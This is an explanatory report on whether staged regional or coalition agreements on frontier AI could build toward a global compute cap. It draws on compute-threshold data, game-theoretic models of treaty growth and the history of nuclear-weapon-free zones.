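# Staged regional agreements on frontier AI development: can they build on one another?

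## What is a staged regional agreement on frontier AI?

A staged regional agreement on frontier AI begins with a limited group of countries and a modest obligation, which its founders intend to follow with stricter obligations, more members or both. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Supporters hope these steps could lead to a strict, widely shared limit on how far anyone may develop such models, or on the computing power used to develop them.

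As of December 2026, no known international accord sets such a limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for one and noted that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Most of the evidence on whether small agreements grow into large ones therefore comes from other fields, such as arms control.

A regional agreement is attractive because it can start without the United States and China, but those two countries hold most of the world's means of building frontier AI.

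### Frontier AI, compute and thresholds

The frontier changes over time. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the frontier then but is far behind it in 2026. An agreement needs a way to identify the models it covers, and most proposals use compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. In training, a developer creates the model by running enormous numbers of calculations over text, images and other data.

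The unit for training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the time they run, and the share of that speed they reach in practice.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, lists the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, cost about $490 million and took 246 million hours on H100s, the Nvidia chips that serve as the usual yardstick for AI hardware. A hundred thousand H100s would need more than three months to do that much work. These figures are reasonably consistent. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 246 million hours at full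 speed would give nearly 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and chips in real training runs fall well short of full speed.

These numbers are rough because xAI's public statements are often vague. Grok 4 is also only the largest known case, and newer models may well have taken more compute. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models.

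A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Scholefield and colleagues give two reasons why proposals use compute thresholds. First, more training compute tends to bring more capability, and more capability can bring more danger, so a threshold works as a first filter. Second, compute depends on physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, which makes it easier to detect, count and withhold than data or ideas. Researchers disagree about what to count (only the initial training, or also later refinement and use), and a fixed threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less compute.

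### What an agreement can restrict

Many rules on AI govern how it is used. A group of countries might ban employers from letting software reject job applicants, or armies from letting it choose targets, but a company could still train any model it liked. An agreement that limits development applies earlier, to the training run or to the chips used for it.

A duty to report lets developers train a model above a threshold as long as they report on it, whereas a cap forbids them to train it. Executive Order 14110, which US President Joe Biden signed in 2023 and his successor revoked, required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. Some proposals fall between the two. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Other proposals,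 including Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation and the 2023 proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would reserve the largest training runs for one international laboratory.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | Grok 4's estimated compute, as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti and Wasil, lower threshold | 10^21 | Regulation begins | 500,000 |
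| Bilge, lower threshold | 10^23 | Only a joint international laboratory may develop | 5,000 |
| Miotti and Wasil, upper threshold | 10^24 | Only a multinational consortium may develop | 500 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The model counts as one "with systemic risk" | 50 |
| Bilge, upper threshold | 2.5 × 10^25 | Prohibition | 20 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Developers must report | 5 |

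The caps in the table are only proposals, and developers have already far exceeded them. A frontier state, meaning a country where frontier AI is developed, that signed Bilge's prohibition would have to stop its companies from doing something they do now. A reporting duty would require some paperwork. So a country's consent to the duty is weak evidence that it would ever consent to the cap.

### Who an agreement would have to bind

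Few organizations develop frontier AI. Using Epoch AI's hand-picked database, Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models in 2025. Companies working alone produced 87 of them. The United States accounts for 50, China for 30 and South Korea for 5; France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong have one each. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, the Chinese company Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so a strict limit would probably affect fewer developers than these counts suggest.

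Estimates of who uses the chips support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts all hardware into H100-equivalents. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The ranges are wide; Google DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. All five are American companies or belong to one.

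Together they come to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's worldwide figure of 17.1 million. Epoch AI likewise concludes that there is a lot of AI compute that the leading developers don't use. A limit that named only today's leaders would therefore leave most of the world's AI chips available to others.

An agreement could therefore also cover the companies that own and make AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

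*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) gives a common starting point for countries' shares of AI computing power: about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU. The American and Chinese shares match Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters as of May 2025. These shares are based on a sample of the world's AI computing power. The blueprint's own chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries, which together make up less than a tenth of Stanford HAI's world total.

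A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and domestic production data, puts 72% of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two sets of figures use different methods, so they don't show that China's share fell from 15% to 10%. Smuggling also makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and its middle estimate would be about a third of all Chinese compute. There is little newer data for Europe. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which is part of a scenario project, assumes a share of about 5% in 2031.

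Shares by country are also an incomplete measure of control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many systems rent out their capacity remotely, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it. For example, Epoch AI's data includes a 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and to operate with several US companies. Its chips would be in the Gulf, but American developers might do most of the computing.

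### Regional accords, coalition accords and global treaties

A regional accord is an agreement among countries in one part of the world or within a regional organisation. The EU AI Act is the nearest existing case, though it is an EU law and contains no cap. A coalition accord is an agreement among a limited group of countries that share an outlook or an interest, regardless of location. A treaty between Canada, Japan and Norway would be an example.

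Neighbours in a regional organisation often already have a secretariat, a court or a habit of making common rules. A coalition is not limited by geography, so its founders can choose members for what they bring, such as a place in the chip supply chain.

The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues proposes a coalition of "AI bridge powers", countries with research talent, data and compute but without the scale to sustain frontier development alone. They overlap heavily with the middle powers, countries with economic or diplomatic weight that are neither the United States nor China. Under the blueprint, the bridge powers would pool their resources to build frontier models, with responsible development as one of the goals. Proponents argue that such a partnership might make its members more credible when they later negotiate limits. It would also add another developer at or near the frontier,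 which seems at odds with working towards a cap. The term "coalition accord" refers only to who belongs to an agreement, so such an accord may or may not restrain development.

A global treaty is open to all states and aims to include nearly all of them, or at least all that could build frontier AI. Scholefield and colleagues list the reasons researchers give for preferring international agreements to national law: the chip supply chain crosses borders, so checking compliance takes cooperation; harm from AI also crosses borders; and competing states may neglect safety. These reasons count against a purely regional accord almost as much as against a national law. An accord among eight countries does little for them if the dangerous model comes from a ninth, so the case for regional accords depends heavily on what comes after them.

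### How one accord can build on another

Deepening means the same members accept stricter rules. For example, ten Southeast Asian countries might first require companies to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP, then five years later forbid such runs without a joint licence.

Widening means adding members under the same rules. For example, the Nordic countries might agree on a cap, and Canada, Japan and Brazil might then sign the identical text. The number of members can be misleading, because on Epoch AI's newer estimate, all countries other than the United States and China together account for less than a fifth of the world's AI compute. An agreement without those two countries could grow to a hundred members and still leave out most of that compute.

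Linking means that separate accords adopt common rules and join up. A South American accord and an African one might adopt the same threshold and reporting form, then recognise each other's inspections and finally merge. Real sequences can combine these processes. For example, an accord might widen first, losing some depth as it softens its rules to attract a large new member, and then tighten them again.

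A sequence builds only if an earlier step makes a stricter or wider one more likely than it would otherwise have been, and none of these patterns is enough to show that. Suppose five countries adopt a reporting duty and, seven years later, a cap. The order alone doesn't show that the duty made the cap more likely. The five governments may have wanted a cap all along, or a serious accident may have frightened them into one, with the duty playing no part. The right comparison is between the probability of a cap with the reporting duty in place and its probability in the same world without the duty.

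By this standard, a step can build toward a later one that will probably never happen. The reporting duty would qualify if it raised the chance of a cap from 2% to 6%. A step can also make a later one less likely, for instance if governments cite the duty as proof that they have dealt with the matter and pressure for a cap fades.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the first step, so evidence of its effect has to be indirect. Useful evidence includes whether the later agreement took over inspectors, definitions or data from the earlier one, and whether countries that had refused to join changed their position because of the earlier agreement. A comparable group of countries that skipped the first step would provide the best evidence. If they reached the strict rule just as soon, the first step probably did not matter much.

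## Why might one agreement make the next easier, or harder?

Economists and political scientists have proposed several ways an early agreement could make a later one more likely. Most of these proposals concern trade or pollution. Each depends on an assumption about what countries gain from joining, and some of these assumptions fit frontier AI much better than others.

### Starting with the committed few

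*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that an agreement that begins with its most committed members tends to become stricter than one that begins with everybody. Its model places countries on a line according to how strict a common rule each would like. With eleven countries, for example, country 1 wants the strictest rule and country 11 the loosest. The members choose one rule for all of them by simple majority vote, and the median member's preferred rule wins because it beats any other proposal. The median is country 6 if all eleven are members but country 3 if only countries 1 to 5 are, so the smaller group adopts a much stricter rule.

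That comparison doesn't yet show that the order of joining matters, because if countries 6 to 11 join later, the median moves back to country 6 and the early strictness disappears. The founders can prevent this by admitting each outsider only once it has come to want a strict rule, or by making the rule hard to loosen. Downs and colleagues assume that changes need a two-thirds majority. Suppose members tighten the rule one step at a time for as long as two-thirds of them agree. Eleven founders would stop at country 8's preferred rule, because only seven of them want a stricter one and a two-thirds majority takes eight. Five founders would get as far as country 4's. The other six countries can then join one by one without loosening the rule, because even at the end only seven members want a looser one, one vote short. The same eleven countries therefore end up with a much stricter rule than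 if they had all founded the agreement together.

The result depends on two assumptions, that the same rule applies to everyone and that outsiders want membership enough to accept being outvoted. A cap written as a single compute threshold satisfies the first assumption. The second holds inside the EU, where governments already accept majority votes, but the United States and China have never accepted such a vote over their AI companies.

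Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, attributes the conflict between breadth and depth to holding every member to the same rule. Suppose two countries care about a shared sea and a third doesn't. The third wants to keep polluting, but it gains nothing if the other two pollute more. A treaty can therefore set a mild limit for the third country and keep strict limits for the other two.

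In Gilligan's model, each country *i* chooses a level of pollution *x*ᵢ. It has a preferred level *z*ᵢ for itself and would like everyone else at zero, so its payoff is −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² minus the sum of the squares of the others' pollution. One country proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member, and every invited country must accept it. In one example, four countries prefer a level of 1 and a fifth prefers 2, so without a treaty they emit 6 in total. A treaty among all five brings the total down to 2.182. The fifth country only has to come down to 1.34, and the other four emit about 0.84 between them. If the four leave the fifth out, it stays at 2 and they emit 1.465 between them, for a total of 3.465. The committed countries cut further when the reluctant one joins because it cuts its own pollution in return.

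Gilligan acknowledges, however, that the fifth country would be better off outside, benefiting from the others' cuts. It joins only because he assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited country accepts, which is seldom true of real treaties. Under that assumption, staying out just prolongs the negotiations.

An AI agreement could easily set different obligations for different countries. The United States might accept inspectors in its data centres while Norway only reports chip purchases. This flexibility suits reporting and inspection better than the cap itself. In Gilligan's model, every country's pollution adds to the harm, so even a partial cut by the least willing country helps. But with frontier AI, a single country with a loose cap could leave the others almost as exposed as before.

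Flexibility also takes negotiating effort. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement for all states wastes incentives by offering the same terms to countries that find compliance easy and those that find it hard, but tailored deals require many more negotiations. An AI agreement would need only a handful of tailored deals because there are so few frontier states.

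Political scientists disagree about how general the trade-off is. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the usual version too simple because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific the obligations are. An AI accord with a loose limit but demanding inspections, for example, would be hard to classify as deep or shallow. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov expect the trade-off in initial trade agreements, where a large group of states wants many different things, but not in follow-up agreements. If that carries over to AI, founders would have to be selective about members at the start but could be less so later.

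### Why small agreements tend to stay small

There is no world government to force countries to keep treaties. Barrett (1994) therefore asks in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* which agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He explains a simple version in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

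Each country's payoff is ωQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total pollution that all countries cut, q is the country's own cut, ω is its gain from each unit cut anywhere, and c determines how quickly its costs rise. A country acting alone cuts ω/c, the point at which the next unit would cost it as much as it gains. When k countries sign an agreement and maximise their combined payoff, each counts the benefit to all k members and cuts kω/c. A new member therefore gains because the other members cut more, but it also has to cut more itself, and its cost rises with the square of its cut.

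A member stays in an agreement only if its payoff is at least what it would get by leaving. For an agreement with k members, this condition simplifies to (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, which fails for any k above 3, regardless of the number of countries in the world or the size of the benefit. Barrett's example has ten identical countries, with ω = 10 and c = 0.25.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | World total |
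| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Once an agreement has three members, an outsider gets 6,200 but would get only 5,600 as the fourth member, so it stays out and the agreement stops growing. The agreement achieves about 12% of what full cooperation would add.

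This result depends on the members cooperating fully to maximise their joint payoff. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* drops that assumption, and in its model a coalition can start small and grow large over time. It also describes a trade-off between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones.

Barrett's numbers illustrate why modest obligations can help. Suppose each member gives the other members' benefits only two-ninths of the weight it gives its own. All ten countries are then only just willing to stay. Each cuts by 120 units, the same as each member of the three-country agreement, and the world total rises to 102,000. But the members can't then tighten the agreement, because if they give each other's benefits any more weight, at least one country gains by leaving. This is a problem for staged AI accords.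 Many countries may join a reporting duty precisely because it requires little of them, and they may leave when it becomes a cap, unless something in the meantime has made a cap less burdensome or staying out less attractive.

The limit of three members is specific to this example. With other cost and benefit functions, Barrett found that stable agreements could include anywhere from no countries to all of them, though when many countries were involved, large agreements formed only where cooperation could add little. In a repeated game, members can punish a defector by cutting less themselves, but according to the FAO report, even infinite repetition may not sustain full cooperation. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, concludes that the number of countries able to sustain cooperation varies with the problem, from fewer than three to 200 or more.

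Frontier AI looks more promising than climate change on this count, because few countries have to restrain themselves. If Barrett's example contained only two countries, both would sign. But the countries in his example all want everyone to pollute less, and each cares only about its own payoff. Two governments that see frontier AI mainly as a contest, in which each loses whatever the other gains, would have little to agree on.

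### Making it costly to stay outside

Barrett's outsiders stay out because they benefit from the agreement anyway. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a penalty unrelated to the climate. Club members commit to a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated the club with 15 countries and regions, 11 tariff rates from 0% to 10%, and four target carbon prices.

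No region joins the club without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 per ton of CO2, a 3% tariff secures all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5% tariff secures nearly all of them. At $100, the club achieves very little except at the highest tariffs.

In one of his examples, the price is $25, the other high-income countries have already joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff on non-members. Under that tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion a year in trade if it stayed out, and it would gain $36.7 billion if it joined because in the model a country profits from putting small tariffs on others.

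A club can fail by setting its target carbon price too high. At $100, cutting emissions is so expensive that most regions prefer to pay the tariff. With few members left to charge the tariff, staying out costs even less. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one.

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate and that access to the club's markets is worth more to them than what they would give up by joining. A club of middle powers formed to restrain frontier AI would impose its tariffs on the United States and China, which could easily retaliate. A strict cap probably resembles the $100 target more than the $25 one, because a frontier state would have to give up technology it considers vital to its economy and security. It would give up far less under a reporting duty, so a modest penalty might be enough to get more states to accept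 one.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer includes trade measures against countries outside the agreement, so there is a precedent for them. But Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends breaking the climate problem into separate but linked agreements, for example on individual gases. An AI counterpart might have one agreement on chip sales and another on training runs, each with its own means of enforcement.

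Exclusion can also hurt when nobody intends it as a punishment. The economist Richard Baldwin proposed his domino theory of regionalism in 1993 to explain why so many countries were suddenly seeking regional trade deals. When a trade bloc deepens or gains a member, exporters outside it lose sales to competitors inside. The outside exporters then press their governments hard to join, because companies tend to fight harder against losses than for gains. If one country joins, the bloc grows and exporters in the remaining countries lose more sales, so they press their own governments harder. Baldwin had in mind European countries such as Sweden and Austria, which applied to join the European Community as its members were creating a single market.

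His theory depends on companies being hurt by staying outside an agreement. A cap on frontier AI tends to have the opposite effect, because a developer outside the accord can build and sell models that its competitors inside are not allowed to. A domino effect could occur only if membership came with something AI companies badly want, such as chips or access to a large market, and if losing it would hurt them more than the cap.

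### A worked example

A small example with made-up numbers shows how such a process can continue, stall or end before it reaches the countries that matter most. Eight states without frontier developers are considering an accord. The benefit of joining is 2 plus the number of existing members. A state joins if this benefit is at least as large as the burden that joining places on it.

| Order of joining | Value of joining | Cost, first case | Cost, second case |
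| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3rd | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 4th | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 5th | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 6th | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 7th | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 8th | 9 | 8 | 8 |

In the first case the value of joining always stays 1 above the next state's cost, so all eight join in turn. In the second case the process stops at two members, because joining is then worth 4 and the lowest cost among the remaining states is 6. Total costs across the eight states are only slightly higher, at 42 instead of 36, but the increase falls on the states that would have joined next. Side payments of 2 to the third state and 1 to the fourth would restart the process, and the other four would then join without payment. So an agreement that has stalled at two members may still be close to spreading.

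The first case can be extended by adding two frontier states, whose costs of joining are 20 and 25. With eight members, joining is worth 10, so the first frontier state would lose 10 by joining. If someone paid it to join, joining would then be worth 11 to the second, which would still lose 14. Each additional ordinary member adds only 1 to the value of joining, so it would take ten more to bring in the first frontier state without payment.

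But perhaps most of each state's cost comes from the fear that if it stops, the other will carry on and get ahead. If joining together removes much of that fear and cuts their costs to 8 and 9, both are below 10. The two states then join, though neither would have joined alone.

The ordinary members still matter in this version. If only two of them had joined, as in the second case, joining would be worth 4 to a frontier state, and the frontier states would stay out even at the lower costs. This assumes that every extra member makes joining more valuable to a frontier state. If the United States and China care little whether Norway or Chile has signed, the outcome depends almost entirely on how they see each other, and the earlier accord has very little effect.

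One way to arrange joint entry is a minimum participation clause, under which obligations start only once enough countries, or particular named countries, have joined. The United States could then sign without having to stop before China does. In *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements with a stock pollutant*, which models identical countries and a pollutant that builds up over time, only two countries form a stable agreement without a clause, whereas with one the stable agreement has exactly as many members as the clause requires. Even with a clause, each state would still need some way to check that the other had stopped.

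### When early steps change what later ones cost

In the worked example, costs change only when the frontier states join together. Thomas Hale's 2020 theory of catalytic cooperation concerns problems where early action makes later action cheaper, as he argues is the case in much climate policy. Countries that subsidised solar panels early, partly for their own benefit, helped make panels cheap enough for countries with much less interest in the climate. The main difficulty is then getting the first countries to act, and free-riding matters less. Governments can make voluntary pledges and revise them every few years, as they do under the Paris Agreement, and each round can be more ambitious because action has become cheaper.

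Hale's result requires countries that differ in how much they want to act, private benefits for those that act first, and costs that fall as more countries act. Some work on AI safety fits this description. Once a few countries have paid to develop a method for auditing models, others can adopt it cheaply, and companies that already comply in one market may find it easy to comply in the next. Restraint at the frontier is different because the more developers stop, the more customers, chips and researchers are available to one that carries on. That developer would therefore give up more by joining as the accord grows.

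An early agreement can also create opponents of the next one. In the early 1990s the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional trade blocs were building blocks or stumbling blocks on the way to free trade worldwide. He treated this separately from whether a bloc benefits its members at the time, since a bloc may make them richer and still delay a wider agreement. Companies with privileged access to a bloc's market have a reason to lobby against opening it to everyone, because they would lose that privilege. Members of a large bloc may lose interest in equal rules for all if they can extract good terms from outsiders. Trade ministries also have a limited number of negotiators, who can't work on a regional deal and a global one at the same time.

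The first two of these problems arise only where members profit from keeping others out. Nobody profits in this way from a duty to report large training runs, and members would probably be glad to see more countries report. The joint developer that Abecassis and colleagues propose for the bridge powers is more exposed to these problems, because its staff and investors would lose from a strict cap. If two groups of countries each set up such a developer, they could even become rival AI blocs. The shortage of negotiators affects any accord, including one that avoids the first two problems. It is more serious for AI than for trade because the models keep improving while diplomats are busy with other work.

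## What did regional arms control agreements achieve in sequence?

Nuclear-weapon-free zones are the longest series of regional agreements on a dangerous technology. In each zone, neighbouring states promise never to make, acquire or host nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states can promise to respect the zone by signing separate agreements called protocols. Latin America and the Caribbean came first, with the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967. The South Pacific followed in 1985 (Rarotonga), Southeast Asia in 1995 (Bangkok), Africa in 1996 (Pelindaba) and Central Asia in 2006 (Semipalatinsk). More than a hundred countries now belong to one of the five zones.

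The zones spread, and their rules mostly became stricter. It is much less clear that they kept any government from having weapons it would otherwise have had.

### Starting without the holdouts

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 pushed Latin American governments to negotiate, but they disagreed about when a treaty should begin. Brazil wanted it to bind nobody until the whole region and all the nuclear powers had accepted it. Mexico wanted the willing to begin at once. Article 29 of OPANAL's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002), the amended text issued by the treaty's own agency, contains the compromise. It sets four conditions:

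1. Every eligible state in the region ratifies the treaty.
2. Outside states with territories in the zone ratify Protocol I, which extends the ban to those territories.
3. Every nuclear-armed power ratifies Protocol II, promising to respect the zone and never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.
4. The members conclude safeguards agreements, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

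These conditions alone would have let any single holdout keep the treaty from taking effect, but the article's next paragraph lets each signatory waive some or all of them in a declaration attached to its ratification. A state that waives all four is bound immediately. A state could also waive the first and keep the third, and be bound only after the nuclear powers had made their promise. Once the treaty was in force for eleven states, Mexico had to call them together to set up the agency.

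The Tlatelolco Treaty entered into force on 25 April 1969 (NTI, *Tlatelolco Treaty*), a little over two years after it opened for signature. By the start of 1989 it applied to 23 states, according to the summary in *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*.

The waiver does almost the opposite of a minimum participation clause, which protects early joiners by making everyone wait until enough states have joined. It suited this treaty because states that started early gave up so little. Mexico had no weapons programme to stop, so it lost only the option of starting one.

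The clause also let reluctant states delay their commitment. Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, but neither waived the conditions, so both could cite their ratification without being bound by the treaty. Argentina signed without ratifying. Cuba did neither for decades, citing American hostility and the US base at Guantánamo. By 1992 the outside powers had all ratified the two protocols, and the main obstacle was that some states in the region had not fully joined. Argentina and Chile did so in January 1994, and Brazil in May. Cuba ratified on 23 October 2002, bringing all 33 states in the region under the treaty 35 years after it opened for signature.

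### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were the most important absentees. Both had secret programmes to enrich uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or, taken further, bomb material. Both also claimed the right to set off "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for example to dig canals. Such explosions would have required much the same device as a weapon. Both considered the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 discriminatory and refused to join it. Under this global agreement, five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and everyone else renounces them.

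Argentina and Brazil began their rapprochement with small gestures. Their military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. In 1983, before announcing publicly that it could enrich uranium, Argentina told Brazil's president. In 1985, after both countries had returned to civilian rule, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney set up a joint working group on nuclear policy. Sarney toured Argentina's enrichment plant in 1987, and Alfonsín visited a Brazilian one the following year. The visits let each side see what it had previously had to guess at, though they were not inspections. In 1990 Brazil's next president, Fernando Collor de Mello, publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test.

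In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina signed a treaty that banned all nuclear explosive devices and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country reports its nuclear material accounts to ABACC, which chooses inspectors from specialists in both countries' nuclear sectors and sends Brazilians to Argentine plants and Argentines to Brazilian ones. A December 1991 agreement brought in the IAEA, which inspects the same plants and draws its own conclusions. Because two rivals might collude or accuse each other unfairly, the IAEA's separate findings make the results more credible to everyone else.

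Civilian government, the wish for trade and foreign technology, and the fading of the rivalry probably explain most of the change. Tlatelolco contributed by giving both countries a commitment they could accept while they still rejected the NPT. They joined the NPT afterwards, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

Argentina, Brazil and Chile also promoted changes to the Treaty of Tlatelolco before they joined it. The original text let both the IAEA and the regional agency's council carry out special inspections, but the 1992 amendments left that power with the IAEA alone. The regional agency lost some of its authority but gained its most important missing members.

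ABACC has since made it easier for Argentina and Brazil to refuse a stricter step, the IAEA's Additional Protocol. This model agreement from 1997 gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared activities, and both countries have long declined to sign a protocol based on it. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, made the Additional Protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology, but accepted a regional accounting system like ABACC as an interim alternative.

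### What each zone copied and what it tightened

The texts of the later treaties borrow heavily from earlier ones. The Centre for International Law's *1985 South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* (the Treaty of Rarotonga) closes Tlatelolco's largest gap. Tlatelolco defines a nuclear weapon partly by its suitability for war, and Article 18 allows peaceful nuclear explosions, even with devices similar to those in weapons. Rarotonga bans any nuclear explosive device "irrespective of the purpose for which it could be used". It also bans dumping radioactive waste at sea, which was a current concern in the region after decades of nuclear testing.

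The *1996 African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone Treaty* repeats Rarotonga's definition of a nuclear explosive device almost word for word. It adds a ban on research into such devices, a ban on attacking nuclear installations in the zone, and a duty to declare and dismantle any device made earlier, with the IAEA checking the work. The *2006 Treaty on a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in Central Asia* repeats the research ban in nearly the same words. Its members must also accept the Additional Protocol within 18 months, and they may not supply nuclear material to any non-nuclear-weapon state that hasn't accepted the protocol.

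| Treaty | Opened; in force | Needed to start | Main additions | Protocols for the five recognised nuclear powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tlatelolco | 1967; 1969 | Each state may waive the conditions | Regional ban, permanent agency | All five have ratified |
| Rarotonga | 1985; 1986 | 8 ratifications | All nuclear explosives, dumping at sea | All but the United States have ratified |
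| Bangkok | 1995; 1997 | 7 ratifications | Wider sea area, fact-finding missions | No signatures as of mid-2026 |
| Pelindaba | 1996; 2009 | 28 ratifications | Research, attacks on installations, dismantling | All but the United States have ratified |
| Central Asia | 2006; 2009 | All 5 states | Additional Protocol, clean-up of test sites | All but the United States have ratified |

The *1995 Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* has the most detailed procedure for investigating suspected violations. Any member can ask for a fact-finding mission. The members other than the accuser and the accused then have three weeks to reject the request as frivolous. If they accept it, three IAEA inspectors from other countries go to the site.

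The progression isn't entirely consistent. The Bangkok Treaty doesn't explicitly ban research, and the Central Asian zone has no standing organisation, according to NTI's *Central Asia Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (CANWFZ)*. The Treaty of Pelindaba needed 28 ratifications to enter into force, which took 13 years.

Much of the added strictness came from outside the series. The NPT had already banned "other nuclear explosive devices" for most countries in 1968, well before Rarotonga. The Central Asian treaty could require the Additional Protocol because the IAEA had written one after discovering Iraq's hidden weapons programme. Regional treaties are useful because they let willing neighbours make a new global standard binding, but the first zones contributed little to the later zones' strictest rules.

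Rules also tightened mostly from one treaty to the next, with less change to the older treaties. Tlatelolco's amended text still permits peaceful nuclear explosions. Amendments to the Rarotonga and Central Asian treaties require every party's acceptance. Under Pelindaba, however, two-thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, which binds all of them once a majority has ratified it.

### What the nuclear powers accepted

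None of the zones requires its members to turn away foreign ships and aircraft that may carry nuclear weapons, a rule that would have greatly constrained the nuclear powers. Rarotonga lets each member decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft, and Pelindaba repeats the clause almost verbatim. Bangkok and Central Asia have similar clauses. Australia could therefore join a nuclear-free zone and continue to receive American warships.

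The United Nations' *Treaty of Bangkok* identifies two ways in which the Bangkok zone goes further than the others. The zone includes members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which can extend 200 nautical miles from shore, and the protocol bars the use of nuclear weapons from within that area, so a submarine there could not fire one at a target in another region. NTI's page on the Bangkok Treaty attributes the lack of signatures on the protocol largely to American and French objections to the sea area and the security promises.

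Acharya and Boutin (1998) saw the sea coverage in *The Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone Treaty* as an added constraint on China's use of force in the South China Sea. Yet China is now among the powers most willing to sign. In July 2025, Malaysia's foreign minister announced that China had promised to sign without reservation (TRT World, *China to sign treaty on Southeast Asia nuclear weapons free zone*). Malaysian state media added that Russia had also agreed and that the United States was still reviewing the matter. A year later, the zone's members were still discussing signature, according to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

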